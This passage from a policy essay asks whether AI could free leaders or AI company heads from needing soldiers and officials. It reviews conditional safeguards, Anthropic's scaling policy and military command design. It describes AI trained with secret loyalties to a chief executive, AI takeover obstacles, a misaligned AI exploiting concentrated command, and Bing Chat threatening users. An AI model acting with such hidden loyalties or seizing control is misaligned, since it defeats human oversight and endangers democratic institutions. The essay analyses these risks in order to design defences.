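But Michael was also defending his own branch of government's freedom to act. Existing surveillance law also has a gap, because government agencies can buy from commercial brokers large amounts of personal data that they couldn't otherwise obtain. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that officials were getting around limits on data long before AI, and argues that AI makes closing the gap more important. Presumably this is because AI can search the records of millions of people without a large staff of analysts.

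It is also unclear who decides which uses are lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* accepts much of the case for waiting, since Congress can't foresee every design choice in government AI or write rules for all of them. But it calls relying on the executive branch's good faith "equally unwise".

AEI points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with court cases, consumer protection and powers to recall products. But the powers it names mostly restrain companies, and a product recall would not help against a president who wants to keep using the product.

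South Korea is better evidence for relying on general checks, since the checks that stopped Yoon had nothing to do with AI. But they worked partly because soldiers hesitated. Much of the case for waiting depends on a disputed factual question, whether the same checks would work against a leader who had AI to do the soldiers' work.

### Attention to present abuses

Farrell and Shalizi complain that arguments over when superhuman AI will arrive keep hindering research into what AI is doing to institutions now. They also think speculation about such AI has already done harm by helping to inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal bureaucracy. If officials exist only to carry out the leader's programme, and AI will soon do that better, then little is lost by firing them. One of the two asked someone close to DOGE whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national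 security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

That is one conversation, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that the cuts had many causes. Still, the charge is serious because such officials help check a president's power in practice. People who warn about AI-enabled coups share some of DOGE's expectations about AI, but they want to keep human officials in place because AI might replace them.

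Researchers could test whether concern about coups crowds out concern about present abuses by tracking legislative hearings and research grants over time. Some safeguards would address both concerns. Closing the data broker gap, for example, would restrain agencies today and hinder a future leader hunting for opponents. Work such as testing AI systems for secret loyalties is more likely to compete for attention, because it does little about present abuses.

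### How far the "normal technology" view supports waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still consider "normal" technologies. They have since set out a fuller position with Rishi Bommasani, who, like Narayanan, had signed the *Science* article. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places them between people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

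If they are right, there is more time to watch the danger develop, and existing institutions will provide some stability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Planning a coup is an open-ended task, so this is some evidence that a leader couldn't soon leave it to AI. The evidence is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack has worked.

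Armies may also adopt AI faster than other organisations, because commanders can order it. The Pentagon released an AI platform, GenAI.mil, to more than three million staff in December 2025. About two months later, Michael told DefenseScoop that over 1.2 million had used it, for research, documents, spreadsheets and job descriptions. These uses are far from replacing soldiers, but organisational inertia did little to slow this first step.

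Kapoor and colleagues write that existing institutions "need serious reforms" and criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects. Their preferred defence is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate resilience with the response to early internet attacks, when companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

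Kapoor and Narayanan's view therefore supports waiting before giving governments emergency powers or restricting the release of AI models, but not leaving courts, legislatures and oversight bodies as they are. Resilience against misuse by leaders would probably include courts that can act quickly and legislative committees with enough technical staff to examine a government's AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record of building resilience, so anyone who prefers resilience to new restrictions also has reason to start early.

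## The case for preparing now and binding later

Some people who study AI governance want governments to spend the next few years gathering information, hiring experts and agreeing on conditional safeguards, whose burdensome limits take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Most of them developed this approach with companies, terrorists and accidents in mind, so it is unclear how well it would work against presidents, generals and chief executives.

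### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating for now while they build up the ability to regulate well later. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow there. They start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
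2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the AI exists.

A preview draft by Winter and Bullock listed a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The published list leaves it out. The argument doesn't depend on it, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want competent regulators.

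The third assumption needs changing for leader misuse, because the government that does the overseeing may be led by the person who needs watching.

Winter and Bullock's main policies would give governments information and skilled staff. AI companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately, and auditors would later check both. Governments would protect whistleblowers, test advanced models, share what they learn with allies, help companies guard their models against foreign spies, and pay enough to hire top experts. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach. None of these policies would stop anyone from building or selling a model. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They think governments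 should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on such measures, even if each has a 95% chance of being wasted.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. An agency could have changed the figure much faster than the legislature could. But an agency with that power could also quickly change a definition at the president's request. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to supervise such agencies, which is little comfort if the White House is the one misusing AI. A threshold meant to restrain a president should probably be hard to change, even if it becomes outdated.

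### Rules that produce information

To decide which rules to adopt while the evidence is thin, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule.

They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence and usually do little harm if they prove unnecessary. For example, if a government requires companies to register every model above a certain training cost and sets the threshold too low, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily.

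Casper and colleagues don't expect the evidence to appear by itself. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its peers. They argue that such rules would lead to heavier ones, as critics fear, only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

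Nearly all these measures apply to AI developers. An equivalent rule for leaders would require ministries and armies to register any AI that can use force or track citizens, record whose orders it obeys, and report every change to its instructions. A rule that went beyond disclosure would forbid AI that is loyal to one person.

Process rules have greater downsides for an army than for a company, though. A full register would show an enemy how many armed machines the army has and what they can do. The army could report in confidence to a legislative committee instead, but then journalists and voters couldn't check the figures.

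### If-then commitments and what became of them

The idea of a conditional limit on AI took shape in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped develop it for AI companies. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explained it to a wider audience. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

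His main example is a model that could guide someone without specialist training through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that couldn't do both should not release or even store the model. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would involve amateurs making real weapons, so testers use easier tasks and set the trigger for these safeguards early, to leave a safety margin.

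People who disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it soon also expect protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would lead to outside audits and then to regulation, perhaps within a few years. He didn't expect voluntary promises to hold for long against large commercial opportunities. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

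According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of these commitments, 11 others followed, and the frameworks helped shape AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The two state laws mainly require companies to publish information. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the strictest part of its framework, a pledge to pause development if safety work fell too far behind. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

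In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky said that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes. He had always expected the idea to work through regulation. A critic objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. The same objection applies to a president who promises restraint by executive order, because he could cite a foreign rival to justify changing the order as easily as Anthropic cited its competitors.

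### Crisis plans, and the difference between a draft and a law

Chatham House, a British think tank, uses similar reasoning to argue that governments should prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for emergencies. It finds that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms more than they create new ones. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations and means of enforcement in advance, and leave some parts adjustable. One precedent is a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. It was ready years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

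Chatham House proposes national contingency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. The government could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict how AI operates, subject to strict transparency rules and limits set by the courts.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, urges the American government to get better at spotting AI risks, changing policy quickly and containing incidents. It recommends planning now for compulsory information sharing and testing, in case voluntary arrangements with AI companies fail, as well as preparing contingency plans for particular scenarios and reporting regularly to Congress. The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, both part of the Executive Office of the President, would jointly lead the working group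 that writes those reports. That arrangement makes sense for a foreign cyberattack, but if the threat came from the president, Congress would be relying on his own staff to report it.

A draft also has no effect until someone adopts it. The hydrofluorocarbon draft had to wait until enough governments agreed, and Chatham House acknowledges that using prepared measures in a crisis still depends on political will. This is tolerable in a pandemic, when most governments want to respond, but a leader who is causing the crisis will try to block the response. A draft bill is therefore much less useful against leader misuse than a law already in force whose limits apply once a trigger is met.

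This makes preparing now more like building now than it first appears. The legislature has to pass the law early, while the leader still needs its votes, and only the limits take effect later. Such a law should also be easier to pass than an immediate limit, since a sitting president may expect it to restrain only his successors.

### The parts of a conditional safeguard

A conditional safeguard needs a trigger, someone to measure it, someone to declare it met, a consequence and a way to end the safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a working but voluntary example.

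Anthropic's most important trigger concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, ordinary progress is ninefold (3 × 3). Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

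Anthropic also assesses the risks itself. Its experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the report is adequate and whether development should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses.

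On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner says both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met early, but another company could use the same discretion to declare it late.

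The strictest consequence applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause for reasons other than a written trigger, so the pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back, but weak evidence that a written trigger makes it do so.

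In the policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, leading developers show that even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use AI to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. Its chief executive helps propose changes to the policy, but the board has to approve them.

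### A draft for a head of state

The same parts could make up a law on military AI. Suppose a legislature passed the following while its army still had very few armed robots:

1. **Trigger:** machines that can use force without a human operator reach 5% of the armed forces, or 5% of the forces stationed near the capital.
2. **Measurement:** the legislature's audit office counts them every six months, using inspections and the manufacturers' delivery records.
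3. **Declaration:** the chief auditor announces the result. If anyone prevents the count, the trigger counts as met.
4. **Consequence:** the army may not buy or activate more machines until a majority of all legislators approve.
5. **End:** the approval expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

Davidson thinks a 10% share could be enough for a coup, so the 5% figure leaves the kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommends.

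It is hard to measure how much of an army is machines. An army with 100,000 soldiers and 4,000 machines is 3.8% machines. If each machine does the work of three soldiers, the machines equal 12,000 soldiers and the share is 10.7%. If each machine counts as one soldier, a government that cut its soldiers to 60,000 would raise the share to 6.3%. The law ought to cover such a cut, because the army has lost people who might refuse an order. But the government could then enrol 20,000 reservists who never report for duty and bring the share back down to 4.8%.

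The capital has a separate limit because a plotter doesn't need to control the whole country, and 4,000 machines spread thinly across a large army could gather in one city.

The draft law also misses a lot. Inspectors can count robots, but not copies of a program that hacks or plans strategy, so the law would do little about exclusive access. A count also doesn't reveal whose orders the robots secretly obey. Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments work less well for risks that build up through many small incidents than for sudden catastrophes. Many executive coups happen gradually, and a leader could take each step while staying below every threshold.

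### When the leader controls the trigger

A president might get around this law without openly breaking it. He could classify the number of machines, keep inspectors off certain bases, store the weapons separately and call the robots surveillance equipment, or replace the chief auditor with an ally. In South Korea, the safeguards that relied on President Yoon to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law had almost no effect, but the Assembly had the power to end martial law by a vote, and it did. This suggests that a leader should control as few parts of a conditional safeguard as possible.

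Outsiders can do the measuring. When Anthropic's policy calls for external review, the reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then published both its original review and an update, and explained how they differ. Amodei now wants the law to go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among Amodei's proposals evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Legislative inspectors could work inside an army in much the same way. But a company that invites reviewers wants the review to succeed. An army that has inspectors forced on it may hide things from them, and they can't ask to see a programme they have never heard of.

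Companies and governments can share secret information about their AI with more people. Anthropic's policy requires it to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. Until July 2026 it had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, but it narrowed the rule because some of the information might be too sensitive. Governments will probably also feel pressure to restrict access as their AI becomes more powerful. Winter and Bullock support an American bill to protect AI whistleblowers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. California's law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Neither kind of protection helps once a leader has used obedient AI to replace everyone who might have spoken up.

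The draft law's third clause is meant to stop a leader from blocking the declaration by obstructing the count, but he could still appeal to a foreign threat. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, so that a company could stop complying if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. A military version of this clause would be dangerous if a president could invoke it, because he also directs the intelligence services that would report on the rival. The legislature could keep that decision, but it would still depend largely on what those services told it.

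Some preparations could make leader misuse easier. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals, even though much earlier work on AI governance favoured them as a defence against terrorists and runaway AI. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for use in wartime and against foreign adversaries to punish a company for a lawful position in contract talks. They also note that people might want the government to have those powers in a real emergency. Chatham House's proposed contingency powers raise the same difficulty.

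Winter and Bullock prefer measures that help a government protect people without also helping it threaten them, such as building skill in testing AI models. They also suggest banning officials from using AI systems that do badly on tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. The tests would have to be reliable, and someone other than the leader would have to run them.

The army may refuse to stop even if the auditor declares that the trigger has been met. Cutting off funding would probably halt the factories, because they have to pay workers and suppliers, but the machines already in service would still follow orders.

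## Would AI free a leader from needing other people?

Soldiers, officials and engineers can stop a leader today because he can't carry out his plans without them. Much of the disagreement about when to build safeguards is about whether good enough AI would change that, and how soon. If leaders will need willing people for decades, the existing checks should keep working and waiting adds little risk. But work on safeguards that take a long time to build has to start now if that need could vanish within a few years.

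AI could remove most of the practical check that comes from needing other people's cooperation, even if a leader still needed some help. It would only have to reduce the number of people he needs until he could choose each of them himself. Suppose a plot involves 2,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that they all keep quiet is about one in 500 million. With 20 people, it is about 82%. The true figures would differ, because real people influence each other and a plotter would choose them carefully.

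A leader now needs willing people for surveillance, persuasion, administration, coercion and, if the leader heads an AI company, AI research. AI has progressed much further on some of these tasks than on others.

### How far AI can do each task in late 2026

AI has already reduced the number of people needed for one kind of surveillance. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) says that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI for analysing video, can do what once took 2,000. Clearview AI, which supplies facial recognition to American police, holds more than 60 billion images. A leader would still need people to arrest those the software finds.

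AI research may be the next closest to not needing people. Anthropic has already said that its threshold for AI-accelerated research has been met, based largely on what it expects to happen. But it still employs human researchers, and an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would have to hide it from them.

Rozenshtein's example of AI persuasion is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe a system that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He says the Chinese government has used the system against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. Leaked documents are better evidence of what a company built than of whether it changed anyone's mind. A plotter also needs a particular kind of persuasion, because he has to convince officers within hours that everyone else has already joined him.

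American agencies have widely adopted AI for administration. By 13 April 2026, the federal government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But the number of uses doesn't measure how many officials an agency could do without. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace a bureaucracy.

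AI is furthest behind in coercion, at least on the ground. It can do some of the planning, so a leader could probably replace his staff officers well before his infantry. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system worked on courses of action, the alternative plans that staff officers prepare for a commander. An F-16 flown by AI has also fought human pilots successfully in mock dogfights. But according to *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), the "AI-enabled" drones that armies now field still mostly have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

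### Why coups and crackdowns fail

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled one of the main datasets on coups. *coups and regimes*, which cites their work, reports 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Attempts are rare, at about 4 a year for every 100 countries.

These figures mostly cover attempts to unseat a leader, so they provide little evidence about leaders who extend their own power. All 13 coup attempts in Venezuela failed, but the country is also Davidson's main example of a successful executive coup.

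A success rate of one half also doesn't mean that a typical plot has an even chance. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects the risk they will accept. If a plotter would gain *G* by winning and lose *L* by failing, he should move once his chance of success reaches *L* / (*G* + *L*). That threshold is 50% if *G* and *L* are equal, and 67% if *L* is twice *G*.

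If that is right, the success rate would be a poor warning sign. AI that made coups easier would lead plotters to attempt more of them, but about the same share would succeed, so researchers should track the number of attempts instead. The model assumes that plotters judge their chances well, but Yoon did not.

Capozza also argues that influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and proximity, and that numbers alone add nothing. A leader already has command and proximity. A few hundred armed machines near the palace might therefore help him more than thousands at the border.

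Singh's *Seizing Power* explains what happens once a coup has begun. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, he models it with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather make the same choice than different ones. Suppose one commander favours the coup and a second favours the government. If both join the coup, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both stay loyal, these payoffs are reversed, and if they split, both get 0. The second commander does better by joining a coup he dislikes if he thinks the first is more than two-thirds likely to join. A reviewer for War on the Rocks compares this to surrounding a hesitant politician with your own supporters so that he thinks the matter is already settled.

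If machines that obey the plotter replaced the first commander, and everyone knew they would join the plot, the second commander could no longer exploit doubt about what they would do, and he would join too. Machines loyal only to the plotter would therefore add certainty about one side's behaviour as well as firepower. The same certainty would help the government if everyone knew that the machines would refuse an illegal order.

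Singh backs his theory with a statistical test and with case studies of successful and failed coups in Ghana, where he did fieldwork. The test finds a correlation that fits his account, but it uses indirect measures of how much military coordination matters. He also covers the Soviet coup of August 1991, in a chapter that Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* praises for its sources. Coups from the top of an army succeed much more often than coups from the lower ranks, yet the Soviet plotters failed even though they included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They failed partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament.

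Governments need soldiers and police to carry out crackdowns, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains a government. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, and if a government harms the communities they come from, they can overthrow it or stand by while others do. AI could weaken both restraints by automating these forces, and governments might also use it to predict unrest and suppress it early.

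Governments that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But they still need soldiers, so they show only that a state can outgrow its need for taxpayers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts like this one tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before machines could do soldiers' work, the need for soldiers would still restrain leaders.

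### Rozenshtein on control of the bureaucracy

A leader who seizes power gradually may need his officials more than his soldiers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks AI tools available now or in the next few years could give a president control over those officials. He writes that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Officials can delay a directive, misread it or never hear of it. President Truman predicted in 1952 that Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

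He describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the presidency:

1. Constant AI-enabled attacks could justify permanent emergency powers.
2. Automated monitoring could let the government enforce every law against everyone, when limited staff now force it to choose.
3. AI could flood public debate with government messages tailored to each citizen.
4. Secrecy, combined with AI that nobody can fully explain, could put national security decisions beyond oversight.
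5. AI could apply the president's preferences to every decision in the executive branch.

The first four extend what a president can do, and the fifth changes how much of it he controls. For the fifth, Rozenshtein starts with events in 2025, when the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation and DOGE used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to classify the replies. DOGE later asked employees to list their week's accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same methods could search every email and memo for signs of disloyalty. Meta couldn't prevent DOGE from using Llama, because anyone can run the model without the company's help.

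The next step would be to train a model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it to check that they fit his priorities. A president can usually follow 20 or 30 big issues, but the model could produce a position on matters he had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic labels. His staff would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and correct it where it had drifted. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could affect presidential records.

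This is a strong argument about quiet resistance. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a LawAI research agenda, similarly says that subordinates resist some orders today because their incentives differ from the president's. An official can't stall for long by pretending to misunderstand an order if software compares his work with the order every day. And software that approves flights automatically would not have asked what the helicopters were for, as a South Korean colonel did three times.

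Open refusal is harder to remove. In Rozenshtein's example of perfect immigration enforcement, AI identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa, but human officers still carry out its millions of directives and could refuse, though the AI might find replacements for them more quickly. The DOGE case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting replies to an email is much simpler than running an agency, and nobody has shown that the sorting was accurate.

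A model trained on a president's public statements would also be little help with an illegal plan. He is unlikely to have announced the plan in his speeches, so he would have to tell the model what he really wants, or tell the people who maintain it, who would then know about the plan.

In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, AI even takes control away from the president. A foreign AI probes the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes the American military's AI responds by disabling foreign air defences and power grids. The president learns of this at breakfast. Such a system could start a war by following rules that officials approved months earlier. The danger is more that reckless leaders will set those rules badly than that a leader will use the system to decide everything himself.

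### How much of Steckler's scepticism applies to leaders

Steckler argues that AI acting on its own is unlikely to defeat an army. It would have to capture existing weapons, build new ones or frighten commanders into standing down. He once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He accepts that AI could overcome any single obstacle but thinks that together the obstacles make a takeover improbable.

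A head of state starts from a much better position, as the table shows.

| Obstacle for AI acting alone | Does it hold back a leader in command? |
|---|---|
| The AI must want to seize power | No, because the leader supplies the motive |
| It must capture or build weapons | No, because he already commands an arsenal |
| People must be careless enough to give it control | Much less, because he can order the handover and call it modernisation |
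| Weapons are under guard and offline | Partly, because he can order the armoury opened but someone must open it |
| Drones need people to launch and fly them | Yes |
| Armed forces replace equipment slowly | Yes, though he may need only enough machines for the capital |
| The rest of the army must stand aside | Yes, though it would have to defy its own commander |

If AI acting alone had an even chance of clearing each of seven obstacles, it would clear them all less than 1% of the time. A leader who faced the same odds but could skip three of the obstacles would succeed about 6% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and the obstacles aren't independent. A major war, for instance, could speed up purchases of autonomous weapons and also make people more willing to hand over control.

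Steckler's best evidence is how slowly armies change. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. His earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants. So a president can't automate the army simply by ordering it.

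A leader doesn't need to automate the whole army. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and replacing all of that would take decades. In South Korea, about 1,900 police officers were enough to close off parliament. A government could buy 2,000 machines within an ordinary budget and justify them with a routine purpose, such as guarding public buildings. The leader would then need the rest of the army to do nothing, which on Singh's account it may do if it expects him to win.

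The need for drone crews is a better protection. If each drone needs two people, 1,000 drones need 2,000 willing people, about as many as the police operation in Seoul involved. If one person can run 50 drones, 20 are enough. Torges (2026) notes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that soldiers in today's forces are sometimes expected to use independent judgement, and that automation could remove it. As long as Steckler's description of drones stays accurate, a leader would find it hard to clear a parliament without soldiers, though he might not need them to hack his opponents or monitor his officials.

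### Whether a company could do without a government

The head of an AI company has the opposite problem, with plenty of AI but no army. nonplus gives company leaders acting without a head of government only about an 8% chance of ending up in control of the future, mainly because their own government would probably notice the growing threat and could stop it.

Cotra describes how a government could lose that power. Governments will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Today they can choose among several companies of similar ability. But once AI speeds up AI research, a short lead could become a large one. If research goes ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The government might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI.

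In that position, a company could sell the government AI that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive. It could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Steckler quotes Cotra as an example of the view he disputes, and his doubts apply especially to the second plan, because new weapons still need factories. The first plan doesn't need factories, but it does require the army to give the company's AI important work and not notice that it is loyal to the chief executive.

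Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. Keeping several companies evenly matched might also help, but Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. Linch, a commenter on the essay, thinks the government is more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies, which would put a president in charge of what their AI is trained to do.

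The president has forces and legal authority and the company has the AI, so a deal between them would solve both their problems. nonplus ranks an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company as one of the two largest routes to such control.

nonplus's overall estimate of about 23%, most of which involves heads of government, deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The simple model behind part of it takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs, and the ranges are wide. Someone who saw only a 50% chance that superintelligence will both arrive this century and reliably obey its controllers, as the estimate assumes, would put the risk from these routes at about 11 or 12%. Because the estimate starts from superintelligence, it can't be evidence that AI will soon be able to replace a leader's supporters. It is more useful as a guide to which leaders to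 worry about if AI can.

### What would settle the question

The most informative number would be the share of a force that can act without human crews. It should cover the whole operation, including fuelling, loading, repair and communications, because a leader whose robots need daily repairs still depends on mechanics willing to do them. Forces near the capital should have a separate figure. If an army could keep 1,000 armed machines working in a city for a week with 20 people, Steckler's main obstacle would be gone. If it still needed 1,000 people to do this in 2035, those who want to wait would have been right about coercion.

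For administration, researchers could study agencies that have cut their staff and see whether AI kept the work going or a backlog built up. They could also count how often officials' objections delay or change an order, before and after an agency starts screening its work with AI. A sharp fall in that count would support Rozenshtein's argument even if the agency had dismissed nobody, although it could also mean the orders had improved.

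For companies, the two most important figures are how many human researchers have to take part in training a new model and how far the best internal model is ahead of anything outsiders can use. Governments could ask companies for both now.

It is hard to tell from purchase records how much of a state's coercive force could operate without people, since a drone that officially needs a pilot may need only a software update to fly without one. Armies could test this by running exercises in which a small team tries to take and hold a mock government district using only machines already in service. Inspectors would count how many other people had to help and how many of them could have stopped the takeover.

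## Can military command be designed to check the person at the top?

If machines replace soldiers, an army could perhaps still build some of the soldiers' restraint into its chain of command. In an October 2026 article, Torges considers how, drawing on governments' long experience with nuclear weapons, which put overwhelming force under the control of very few people.

### How an order travels

Each level of a military command breaks the orders it receives into smaller ones and passes them down. A general's order to take and hold an island becomes an order to prepare the landing craft a few levels down, and an order to steer one ship to certain coordinates at the bottom. The general controls tens of thousands of people only because each level accepts the authority of the one above. Without that obedience, parts of the army would start working against each other.

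But soldiers don't obey every order. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit what the unit sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Torges calls this a safety valve, because a corrupt order spreads no further than the people willing to pass it on. The special warfare commander in Seoul says he stopped an order to drag legislators out by not passing it on. The same freedom can stop a mistake on its way up. In 1983, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an American missile attack but discounted it and didn't report it, because he knew the warning system was new and untested.

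Automation removes this freedom from the lowest levels of command first. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace human pilots who might have hesitated. In the next step, a human tells a drone mothership to suppress the air defences in an area, and the mothership works out the individual manoeuvres and attacks. The human has moved up one level, and Torges sees no reason in principle why this should stop before only one person is left, at the top.

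The danger depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force, so it grows well before that point. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI could exploit this concentration of control. Torges expects armies to move toward it gradually anyway, because autonomous systems don't tire and an army may feel it has to automate if a rival has.

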